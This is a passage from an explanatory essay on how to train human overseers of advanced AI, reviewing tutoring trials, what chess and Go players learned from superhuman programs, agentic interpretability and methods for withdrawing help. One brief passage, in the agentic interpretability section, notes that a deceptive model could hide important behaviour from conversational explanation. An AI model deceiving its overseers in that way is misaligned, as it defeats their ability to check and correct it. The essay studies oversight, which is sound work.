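Most of these studies tested people soon after the lessons. Olney, D'Mello and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors*, also tested students a week or two later. Over nine weeks in 2011, 34 tenth-graders studied some biology topics with a program called Guru, other topics with human tutors, and others only in class.

| | Before | Straight after | One to two weeks later |
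|---|---|---|---|
| Guru, % correct | 41 | 64 | 55 |
| Human tutors, % correct | 43 | 63 | 56 |
| Class only, % correct | 44 | 49 | 40 |

The pupils' gain over their starting level fell from 0.71 to 0.36 standard deviations with Guru, and from 0.66 to 0.39 with human tutors. The advantage of tutoring over class alone hardly changed, going from 0.50 to 0.45 for Guru and from 0.44 to 0.47 for human tutors, because pupils also forgot the topics they had studied only in class.

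A school deciding whether to pay for tutoring should look at the advantage over class, which lasted. For an overseer, who has to reach a fixed standard, the fall from 64% to 55% matters more. The fall would probably have been larger if the pupils hadn't already seen half the questions on the later test. An employer should therefore wait at least a week or two before certifying that an overseer has learned something.

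### Trials of language-model tutors

Programs such as Andes work from steps their designers anticipated, whereas a language model can respond to unexpected steps, in whatever words the learner uses. Several randomised trials of language-model tutors have produced results ranging from very large gains to none.

The most striking result came from a physics trial at Harvard, which Gregory Kestin and colleagues published in 2025. The 194 students learned one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group exercises. Their median gain was more than twice as large with the AI tutor, and they spent a median of 49 minutes with it, compared with an hour in class. The class was a demanding comparison because it used active teaching rather than a lecture.

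However, the students took the test straight after each lesson, and the instructors had given the AI worked solutions to every problem. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) also points out that the students could choose how long to spend. The result therefore reflects both the quality of the teaching and the effect of letting students set their own pace.

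*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. When a pupil got the first question of a mathematics unit wrong, the platform gave either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person alone or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with a person checking each message before the pupil saw it. The checkers sent 76% of LearnLM's messages with at most two characters changed, and a later review found factual errors in five of 3,617 messages.

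| Help after the mistake | Right on the same question, second try | Right on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human checker | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column is the better measure of learning, because a pupil can get the same question right just by following the tutor's lead. Human tutors beat written hints by almost 26 percentage points on the repeated question but by only 4.5 on the next unit. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next unit is promising but uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points. A person approved every message, so the trial tested an AI and a human together, and LearnLM might have done worse alone.

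*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) removed the human checker and used a much larger group. Each of 2,383 students spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. Before and after that hour, they took a test modelled on the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam. They took the final test without help, and the tutors never saw its questions.

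Students with an AI tutor gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or about two more correct answers out of 27. They gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, with a 90% interval from −2.18 to 1.03. Northcutt and colleagues had decided to call two methods equivalent if this whole interval lay within about four points of zero, which it did. AI and human tutoring also met this criterion on the mathematics section alone, but did not meet it on the verbal section.

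The AI tutors ran on two short prompts with little extra software, and the cheapest cost about seven cents a session. But students disputed about 11% of the mathematics practice answers from one of the smaller models, GPT-5.4 mini. Some of those disputes were probably the students' own mistakes, but someone new to a subject can't easily tell which, and an overseer learning from an AI would have the same difficulty. The final test came right after the lesson, so the trial didn't measure how much students remembered later.

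Contractor and Reyes did test people later, and they used an ordinary chatbot instead of a purpose-built tutor. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about their topic. Half could use AI. The AI group scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and was still 0.21 standard deviations ahead a week later.

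The benefit seemed to depend on how students used the chatbot. Those who asked it to explain things did better than the students without AI on both tests. Those who had it write the essay handed in better essays that day but showed no advantage when they wrote another one unaided a week later. Students chose how to use the chatbot, so more capable or motivated ones may have been more likely to ask for explanations. Only 9% of the AI users mainly had it do the writing, so that group's results are especially uncertain.

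*Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) describes a trial in a university course on mathematical proof, a skill close to what overseers of AI mathematics need. One group of students got a language-model tutor earlier than the other. The early group scored 2.7 points higher on homework, but the groups did not differ significantly on either of the next two midterm exams. The early group scored slightly lower on the first exam, which is the cleaner comparison because both groups had the tutor by the second.

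The trials differ in subject, length and test, so averaging their results would be a mistake. Adak and colleagues' survey concludes that language-model tutors can improve learning, but that the benefit depends on how the teaching is structured and how engaged the learner is. The survey found little evidence on whether learners can apply what they learned to new problems or remember it later. Overseers need to do both, because a tutor can hardly take them through the exact work they will have to judge next month.

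### Why explaining the steps helps

Learners who just read or accept a tutor's explanation tend to learn less than those who have to produce something. In a ranking by the psychologist Michelene Chi, included in VanLehn's slides, learners gain least from reading a worked example, more from copying it, more still from solving a problem, and most from solving one with a partner or tutor. Asking learners to explain each step to themselves or to the tutor, known as self-explanation, is a way to move them up this ranking while they study someone else's solution. It suits overseers because they mostly study work they didn't produce.

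In 1994 Chi and colleagues asked some eighth-graders to explain each sentence of a text about blood circulation, while others read the text twice. The pupils who explained the text improved more. In 2002 Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger had students using a geometry tutor name the rule that justified each step. These students did better on unfamiliar problems than students who only solved problems, even though both groups spent the same amount of time and those who explained their steps solved fewer problems.

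The block on the slope shows how this can work. A student can memorise that the formula has a sine in it, but one who has to say why might answer that a steeper slope lets more of gravity act along it, and none acts along a level surface. That gives the student a way to test the formula, even if they have forgotten which one was in the book. At 0°, the sine is 0 and the block stays still. The cosine is 1, so the wrong formula would have a block on a level table accelerate at 9.8 m/s² with nothing pushing it.

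A tutor also learns more from a student's explanation than from the answer alone. If a student correctly picks the sine because it "usually goes with slopes", the tutor can see that the student hasn't understood. Similarly, an overseer who gives a bad reason for approving a sound program shows that they haven't understood it.

Self-explanation doesn't always help. Kulik and Fletcher list a trial of a database-design tutor in which students who got self-explanation prompts scored 0.36 standard deviations lower than those who used a reduced version without them. People also lose patience with explaining. In the LearnLM trial, the most common reason human tutors changed the AI's messages was to adjust the pace, often because the AI kept asking pupils to explain answers they had already got right. A trainer could ask for explanations only at the steps the decision depends on, such as an unusual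 assumption in a proof or the part of a program that checks passwords.

### What to copy when training overseers

Studies of school pupils are a poor guide to teaching professionals, but there is some evidence from adults in technical jobs. The US Air Force built a program called Sherlock to teach technicians to find faults in the equipment that tests aircraft electronics. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) reports that 20 to 25 hours with Sherlock improved performance on rare and difficult faults about as much as four years on the job.

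Fletcher and Morrison's own report is about the Digital Tutor, which the American defence research agency DARPA developed to train new Navy recruits as computer technicians. They compared 12 recruits who had spent 16 weeks with it against 12 technicians selected by the Navy for their skill, who had an average of 9.6 years' experience. In a realistic troubleshooting exercise, the recruits solved more problems, did less damage and took fewer unnecessary steps. They also did better on a knowledge test.

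The reported difference in troubleshooting was 4.19 standard deviations, but each side had only 12 people, working in teams of three, so that number is too imprecise to take literally. The comparison is still impressive because it tested people on the job itself. However, Matuschak notes in *DARPA Digital Tutor* that a human expert was available whenever the system detected the need for one, and that the published description of the design has too little detail for anyone else to build on.

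The Navy recruits spent 16 weeks on one job, and Bloom's pupils kept being tested until they reached a set score. An employer who offers overseers a one-hour course should expect something nearer to StudentBench's two extra right answers. With more time, a tutor for overseers could combine the features that the evidence supports best:

1. Someone writes the test first, using examples of the decisions the overseer will have to make. Teaching helps most with what it covers, so the lessons should follow from the test.
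2. The overseer works through the reasoning and gets feedback on each step. *multimedia learning with cognitive tutors* (2026) names this as one of two features that make Cognitive Tutors effective. The other is that learners get new problems until they have mastered every skill.
3. After each part, the overseer summarises it from memory. Guru uses such a summary to decide what to teach next, and goes back only over the points that the pupil left out.
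4. The overseer explains the steps that matter most to the decision, and the tutor responds to the explanation.
5. A person keeps an eye on the lessons and steps in when the overseer is stuck.
6. The overseer takes an unaided test at the end and another one at least a week later, with new examples both times.

Nobody has tested this combination on overseers, and the separate effects may not add up.

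Nearly all the school studies score learners on producing right answers, so they can't show whether tutoring helps people notice wrong ones. Sherlock comes closer because it taught people to find faults, but the faults were in equipment that engineers already understood.

The tutors in these studies also relied on human experts, who may not exist for the newest AI work. VanLehn describes a program that can check an essay on why the sky is blue, because its designers know which points belong in the answer. It could help only with the spelling and grammar of an essay on why the blues are popular, since nobody can predict the steps of the argument. A language model can respond to an unexpected argument, but the one in the Harvard trial still had the instructors' solutions to work from.

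The Digital Tutor offers weak evidence of what happens without such an expert. Its designers based the lessons on people who were both skilled technicians and good tutors, but couldn't find a suitable person for computer security, so they taught much of that part through lectures. Security was the only exercise in which the recruits did worse than the experienced technicians, by 0.97 standard deviations. The difference wasn't statistically significant in such a small group, but Fletcher and Morrison suggest the missing tutor may explain it.

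## Learning from systems stronger than any human teacher

Tutoring programs such as Andes and Guru teach things that some person already knows. An overseer of the newest AI work may have to learn from a system that no human teacher can match. Chess and Go players have learned from such systems for years, and researchers can measure what they learned because records of professional games include every move. The players improved, but it is less clear whether they understood the reasons behind the machine's moves or only learned to imitate them. An overseer needs to understand the reasons in order to recognize the machine's mistakes instead of agreeing with them.

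### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched it for chess ideas that people don't use, then tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

For each chess position, AlphaZero's neural network computes lists of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a list of weights $v$, or equivalently a direction in the space of activations. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding activation in $z$ and adding the results gives a score, $v\cdot z$, for how strongly the concept is present in that position.

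To find a concept, they compare the line of play AlphaZero chose with a worse line that it considered and rejected. If the chosen plan aims at some concept, that concept should score at least as high at every step $t$ of the chosen line (+) as at the same step of the rejected one (−):

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every } t$$

Suppose there are three activations, with values (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (3, 1, 1) in the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give scores of 5 and 1, so they satisfy the inequality. The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 2 and 3, so they don't. $\|v\|_1$ is the total size of the weights, and minimising it sets most of them to zero. The resulting direction is called sparse, and the hope is that it captures one idea rather than a mixture. Setting every weight to zero would also satisfy the inequalities,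 so another constraint, such as a minimum gap between the scores, has to rule that out. Adding rejected lines that branch off later narrows the choice of directions.

A position counts as an example of the concept if the same inequalities hold for the lines that start from it. Schut and colleagues used these examples to check whether the concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the full version less than 20% of the time. They trained the earlier version on some of the examples and tested it on others. It learned more from a concept's own examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

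The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept's direction from $k$ basic directions found in AlphaZero's games, and again from $k$ found in human games, and compared the errors:

$$\text{novelty}_k=\text{error}_k(\text{human games})-\text{error}_k(\text{AlphaZero's games})$$

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Passing this filter shows that AlphaZero's games account for a concept better than human games do, but the concept may still occur in human games. Many of the concepts combined familiar ideas in ways that break the usual human rules.

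In one example, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square, but AlphaZero moved it to g5 first. If Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, the bishop goes to e3, but the pawn move has weakened the position of Black's king. In the line AlphaZero calculated, White then gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and gets the better position. Without the pawn on h6, White would be losing.

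### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues taught the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, with no names for the concepts and no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
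|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

(The published table has 7 of 15 for the last entry, but the six-point gain printed beside it fits 7 of 16.)

All four players improved, but the fourth gained only one puzzle. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 whole puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. At 0.32, the average gain would still be more than twice its standard error, so there is still evidence of improvement, but with much less certainty than the paper suggests.

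The grandmasters' study had no control group. They solved different puzzles before and after seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random, but there were so few that the second set could well have been easier. They also mention that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general. A control group that studied AlphaZero's moves on unrelated concepts, like the comparison used for the AI pupil, would have tested this.

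The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is a reasonable standard because AlphaZero is stronger than any person, but a player who rightly disagrees gets no credit. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes a case in which the teaching failed, as well as players who mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. Those players had seen the idea without being convinced by it, but they got the same score as if they had missed it altogether.

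The players couldn't have copied remembered moves, since the final positions were new. Some also gave reasons in their comments. One grandmaster explained that a quiet queen move stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared a later attack. But a general taste for surprising moves could also have raised the scores. A better test of understanding would change the feature the plan depends on. In the bishop example, the tester could put Black's pawn back on h7 and ask whether the queen sacrifice still works, and a player who has understood the idea should say no.

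### Go players after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. On 15 March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo completed its victory over the champion Lee Sedol. For the next year and a half, professionals could see the moves AlphaGo played but not how it chose them. Leela Zero, a free program released on 25 October 2017, displayed the moves it was considering, the chance of winning after each, and how the game would probably continue.

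Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, compared these periods using 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. For each move, they took Leela Zero's estimate $V$ of the player's winning chances after the program's choice and after the player's own:

$$\text{gap}=V(\text{program's move})-V(\text{player's move})$$

The average gap was 3.52 percentage points. It barely changed after AlphaGo's victory but narrowed markedly after Leela Zero's release. Players improved only in their first 50 moves, with no improvement between moves 51 and 140, perhaps because positions by then are too complicated and differ too much from game to game.

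Players doing compulsory military service in South Korea were a comparison group, because they had little or no access to the programs on their bases. Their gap barely changed, while other players' gap narrowed. This suggests that the programs caused the improvement, though the players in the military also missed ordinary practice and competed at most once a month.

Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned from the program's "reasoning processes" and not from its actions alone. But Leela Zero gives only options, numbers and continuations, so the player has to work out why one option is better. Players could also use it to analyze any position as often as they liked, which they couldn't do with AlphaGo. The benefit may have come from the extra information, the unlimited practice or both. Either would be useful for overseers. A developer could show them an AI's finished plan and also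 let them change it and see what the AI expects to happen.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. The Go program KataGo rated the moves. Their quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before superhuman programs appeared, the move that first departed from known sequences was on average about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.1 points.

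Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves still improved.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Moves 21 to 50 still improved.
- They looked at replies made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choice, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. These replies improved too.

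So memorised sequences can't be the whole explanation. The results show that players learned something general, but they may not have understood it. A player can learn a pattern for one corner of the board, or a rule of thumb such as "don't defend here yet", and apply it in a game nobody has played before. That would pass all three tests even if the player didn't know why the rule works.

Players probably did some copying as well. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a program like AlphaGo's successor. The review *Computers and chess masters* reports that a study by Sukwoong Choi and others found decision quality rose by two percentage points in less than two years and then levelled off. Younger players gained considerably more, so age seems to matter too. The study covered nearly 750,000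 moves, according to Treacy (2025) in *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) suggests that professionals now play more complicated games. It measures tension, which is how much the fate of each part of the board depends on the others. The researchers had KataGo predict who would own each area, added a stone at random, and recorded which predictions changed together. Tension in professional games was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high.

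The rise therefore began eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues connect its start with earlier, weaker programs, but only the timing supports this. They also found that modern professionals hadn't adopted the surface habits of a mixed group of engines, which play farther from the previous move and nearer the edge. This doesn't rule out copying, because Leela Zero already resembled human players on these measures, so copying it would not have changed the results. Human error rates still climb as fights build up in the middle of a game, and players have learned to enter positions too complicated for them to handle without mistakes.

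None of this has brought people close to the programs' level. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* compares them by Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. No human has passed 3,900, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. If AI systems in other fields get this far ahead of people, an overseer may be unable to judge most of their decisions unaided, even after very good teaching.

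### A strategy that people passed on

An experiment can show more directly what people learn from a machine. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) gave 1,155 people a planning task that tempts them into a mistake. Participants made ten moves through a network of 12 nodes, gaining or losing points on each link. They could see only the links out of their current node.

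Taking the best immediate reward each time earned at most ten gains of 200. But a player who accepted three losses of 50 could reach links worth 400:

$$10\times200=2{,}000\qquad\text{versus}\qquad 7\times400-3\times50=2{,}650$$

None of the 195 people in the first round found the better strategy, but a small neural network discovered it after about five minutes of training on 1,000 networks.

Brinkmann and colleagues formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. People in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves, repeated them, and then tried the same network themselves. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

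In the generation after the machines, 90% of people chose to learn from a machine. In nine of the 15 groups that had started with machines, at least one person used the better strategy in every later generation. The other six groups lost it. In the groups without machines, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others then learned it. The groups that had started with machines outscored the others by about 405 points in the first generation that learned from the machines, and by 229 in the last.

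Every network people solved was new to them, so they weren't just copying moves. In each generation, about 30% to 50% also described in writing the strategy of accepting losses. They hadn't received written explanations from earlier players, so they must have worked out the rule from watching and practising.

However, a player could follow the rule, take every early loss and do well without knowing why it works. The networks had hidden levels, and the largest rewards were available only from the top one, which players could reach only by taking losses. The researchers had also removed the networks in which chasing immediate rewards beat seeking losses, about 9% of those they generated. This made sense for their purpose, but participants then practised and were tested only where the machine's strategy was better. Restoring those networks would make a good test for overseers, since it would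 show who could tell when the rule fails.

Learners in the task also had an unusual advantage: they could see the scores. Most people (87%) picked the highest-scoring player available. In simulations, good strategies spread less when agents couldn't easily tell who was successful. An overseer reading two research plans from an AI often has no comparable score.

### Agentic interpretability

The grandmasters and the participants in the network experiment learned mainly from examples and could not ask the machine why it had made a move. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding conversation. Interpretability is the study of how AI models work, and its traditional methods inspect the inside of a model. In agentic interpretability, a language model helps a person understand it.

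The proposal has three components. The model offers help without waiting for the right question, for example by clarifying a point or suggesting something to explore. The conversation continues over many turns. Each side also builds a mental model of the other, so the language model tracks what the person knows and misunderstands, while the person better understands how the language model works.

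Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, and her colleagues imagine a language-model version of AlphaZero that teaches a player by Socratic dialogue. It might find that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with complicated positional play. It would then introduce a new concept under a label such as "super_chess_37", set puzzles within the player's zone of proximal development, and answer questions. Such interaction would fill a gap in the original study. Schut and colleagues themselves suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see from its replies why it rejected them.

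Evaluating such a tutor is difficult. Kim and colleagues describe the person as "entangled" in the method, because the person's answers change what the model says next. Two people never receive quite the same explanation, and researchers can't easily repeat a conversation with one thing changed. If the knowledge is superhuman, researchers may also be unable to check the explanation directly. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for people where appropriate, and measuring practical results, such as whether developers find bugs faster.

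Language models are weak stand-ins for people here because they are poor judges of what people find difficult. But researchers can run a fair trial without identical conversations. In StudentBench, every student had a different conversation with a tutor, and random assignment and a common test still made the comparison sound. The harder problem is writing the test when no person knows the material. Chess avoids this because a stronger program can mark the answers, but there is no such marker for a new theory or a safety argument.

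The approach also depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may miss important behaviour, particularly if the model is deceptive, and that direct inspection may be better for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two by changing part of a model's internal processing, asking the model to explain what changed, and comparing its account with what researchers observe. This seems more promising for overseers than conversation alone, because some of the evidence would not depend on the model's explanation.

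### New words for machine concepts

A tutor that teaches "super_chess_37" needs a name for a concept that people have no word for. John Hewitt and three colleagues introduced neologism learning, a way to create such words, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They argue that human languages lack words for many of the concepts that models form, so using an existing word for one of these concepts will distort it.

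A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. To create a new word, the researchers train only that word's embedding on examples of the concept and leave the rest of the model unchanged. In Hewitt's summary, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the examples were very short, single-sentence answers. When the trained model was asked for an answer of the new kind, it gave similarly short ones.

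The researchers then asked the model, Gemma-3-4B, for synonyms of the new word. One suggestion was "lack", which looked like a mistake because a person would expect "short" or "concise". To check, they replaced the new word with "lack" in a request for a tiramisu recipe. Gemma replied with a short introductory line followed by "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." This was closer in tone to the training examples than what Gemma wrote when asked for a single-sentence answer. "Lack" also shortened Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers.

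In what Hewitt calls plug-in evaluation, researchers replace the new word with the model's own description of it and see whether the model behaves the same way. This check matters because a description can sound reasonable and still be wrong. For a word trained on incorrect answers, Gemma once described responses that showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", and another time described cut-off sentences and random characters. A reader would expect quite different answers from these two descriptions, and the check offers a way to choose between them.

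But plug-in evaluation measures what a description does to a model, and "lack" passes even though a person learns almost nothing from it. A description meant for teaching also needs to be tested on people. Researchers could give them the description, show them new answers, and ask which ones fit the concept. If people do no better with the description than without it, it has not taught them the concept. Hewitt also notes that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe their new words. A concept behind a long proof could be much harder to describe than a writing style.

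### Whether some reasoning is beyond teaching

Some machine knowledge may be impossible to teach to people. In pilot experiments, Brinkmann and colleagues found that people discovered simple strategies by themselves, but that strategies requiring long, exact sequences of actions were too complex to learn and pass on. The final task had to fall between the two. They also cite AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins with superhuman accuracy but has not yet given scientists new intuitions comparable to those that Go players gained.

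The difficulty may come from how far an idea can be shortened. The network strategy fits in one sentence, and someone who knows that sentence gets most of the benefit. Suppose instead that a program rates a move by adding up 1,000 small, independent considerations of equal weight. A person who learns ten of them can account for only 1% of the variation in the ratings:

$$\frac{10}{1{,}000}=1\%$$

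Choosing better examples would not fix this, because no short version exists. Nobody knows how much of what advanced AI systems do is like this. Go players' lack of improvement in the middle of games fits the idea, but it could also mean that they hadn't yet found a good way to study those positions.

Evidence from inside the networks is also hard to interpret. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards "alien" representations. But the deeper layers might have dropped information the network no longer needed for choosing a move, without replacing it with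 alien concepts.

The 97.6% of concepts that Schut and colleagues discarded doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable. Their filter required a pupil that understood chess but didn't yet know the concept, so it could also remove ideas that weaker versions of AlphaZero already had. The concepts that passed were teachable to a network with the same design as the teacher. People may fail to learn some of these too, because they have much less working memory and can't study thousands of positions in an afternoon.

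A failed lesson is weak evidence that a piece of reasoning is beyond an overseer. Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture looked like an unexplained formula until Tao found an account of it that starts from multiplying two polynomials. Some of the grandmasters might have learned more with more time and a chance to ask questions. Before concluding that an overseer can't follow the reasoning, it would be sensible for a trainer to try a different explanation, allow more time, and teach at least one other learner.

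## Withdrawing help as the overseer learns

An overseer who can follow a piece of AI reasoning with a tutor's help may still be unable to follow it alone. A trainer therefore has to plan when to withdraw help and which help to remove first. The best-known rule for withdrawing help has done badly in large tests. A simpler method, which removes one step of a solution at a time, has done better.

### More help after failure, less after success

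A rule from David Wood's research on tutoring is that the tutor's help should become more specific after the learner fails and less specific after the learner succeeds. This is called contingent tutoring, because the help depends on what the learner has just done.

*Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring* (Wood and Wood, 1999) describes a program called QUADRATIC that applied the rule to teaching pupils how to expand $(x+n)^2$. It had five levels of help, from a general comment on the pupil's last move to a demonstration of the next one. After a level 3 hint, the program next offered level 2 if the pupil succeeded, or level 4 if the pupil asked for more help.

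A tutor for overseers could use a similar ladder. Suppose an AI has written a function that averages a list of response times by dividing their total by how many there are. The overseer has to find the flaw, and the hints might be:

1. Something in this function is wrong.
2. Look at the division.
3. Could the number you are dividing by ever be zero?
4. Try an empty list.
5. With an empty list, the function tries to divide zero by zero and crashes.

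An overseer who found the flaw after hint 3 would get a level 2 hint if they needed help with the next function.

The rule is sensible, but the evidence for it is poor. *An Experimental Evaluation of Four Face-to-Face Teaching Strategies* (Wood, Wood and Middleton, 1978) reported enormous benefits, but these disappeared when *What it takes to tutor* repeated the experiment with far more children. Hendrick notes that children in the other three groups did about equally well in both experiments, and only the eight children whom Wood's team taught by the rule stood out. Those eight also attempted the task far more often than the children in the replication did, so they may simply have been keener.

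Nienke Smit, who led the replication, says in Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research* that her results don't show that scaffolding never works. She thinks good help depends on timing and dosage, which a simple rule doesn't capture. Wood came to a similar view. Hendrick quotes him asking whether anyone can say in advance "how long you should leave a particular learner to struggle" and admitting that he couldn't.

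### The rule in ordinary classrooms

Three-year-olds solving a block puzzle are very different from professionals reading code. Van de Pol, Volman and colleagues (2015) tested the rule on older pupils and less structured work in *The effects of scaffolding in the classroom*. Thirty Dutch teachers taught 768 pupils, aged 12 to 15, the same five lessons on the European Union. Seventeen of the teachers also learned to find out what pupils understood before helping them, and reviewed videos of their own lessons with a researcher.

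The researchers rated each of the teachers' remarks for control, from 0 (leaving the group alone) to 5 (giving the answer). In one exchange, a teacher asked what "internal market" means, and a pupil said it had to do with the market on Sunday. A teacher who then asked whether the pupil could relate it to the EU and trade would be following the rule, because the pupil had failed and the question gave more help, while one who said "Okay, please continue working" would be breaking it.

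The training raised the share of teachers' exchanges that followed the rule from 43% to 87%, while the other teachers' share hardly changed. But pupils whose teachers followed the rule more closely did not improve more on either test.

One reason may be that teachers took time to find out what each group understood. In the trained teachers' classes, the average wait between visits rose from about five minutes to more than nine. After adjusting for how hard pupils said they had worked, van de Pol and colleagues found on one of the tests that following the rule was associated with larger gains when groups waited a long time for help, and smaller gains when help came often.

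That pattern is weak evidence because it appeared on only one test, and only after the adjustment. The teaching may itself have changed how hard pupils worked, and the researchers judged each teacher on just two conversations per lesson. Still, the rule looked worst when help was available all the time, as it is with an AI tutor. Pupils liked the support more when it followed the rule, so an overseer's satisfaction with a tutor is not good evidence that the overseer is learning.

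A tutor that waits for an overseer to ask for help may also miss the overseers who need it most. QUADRATIC gave specific hints only when pupils asked for them. Among the half of its 42 pupils who knew less algebra at the start, those who asked for more help learned more, and those who made more errors learned less. These are only correlations, but Wood and Wood also cite research in which weaker learners were less aware that they needed help or more reluctant to ask.

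### Removing one step at a time

A trainer can also withdraw help according to a fixed plan. Renkl, Atkinson and Maier (2000), in *From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, did this with worked examples, which are problems with the solution written out. In one of them, a man blurs 40% of his photos and, independently, forgets the flash on 10%. What is the chance that a photo has neither fault? The solution takes three steps:

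1. The chance that the photo is sharp is $1-0.4=0.6$.
2. The chance that he remembered the flash is $1-0.1=0.9$.
3. The chance of both is $0.6\times0.9=0.54$.

The learner studies this complete solution first. The next three problems have the same structure but different stories and numbers, and each leaves one more step blank:

| Problem | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Shown | Shown | Shown |
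| Second | Learner | Shown | Shown |
| Third | Learner | Learner | Shown |
| Fourth | Learner | Learner | Learner |

After each attempt, the learner sees the correct step. The comparison group also had four problems, but studied a complete example, solved a whole problem alone, and then did the same with the other two. Each group therefore had to supply six of the twelve steps, and only the arrangement differed.

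Renkl and colleagues tried this with 35 German ninth-graders learning to calculate electricity costs and 54 American psychology students learning probability. They removed the first step first for the psychology students, as in the table, and the last step first for the ninth-graders.

| Average score | Fading | Examples and whole problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth-graders, same kind of problem | 79% | 62% |
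| Ninth-graders, new kind of problem | 36% | 21% |
| Psychology students, same kind of problem | 54% | 44% |
| Psychology students, new kind of problem | 39% | 43% |

Fading reliably helped with problems of the same kind. On new kinds of problem, the two experiments found differences in opposite directions, neither of them statistically significant. The experiment with psychology students is the stronger one because it assigned people at random, whereas the ninth-graders were in two existing classes taught by one of the researchers.

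Psychology students in the fading group got 66% of their practice steps right, compared with 52% in the other group, and the advantage of fading disappeared once the researchers accounted for this difference. Fading seems to have helped by reducing learners' errors, without making them think harder about why each step was there. Renkl and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with training in self-explanation.

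An overseer needs that combination, because the next flaw may not resemble the last one. The order in which help is removed probably matters too, although these experiments didn't compare the two orders. It seems best to start from the end of a review, with the verdict, because the overseer will answer for it and may just agree with the AI's verdict if they can already see it.

### When help gets in the way

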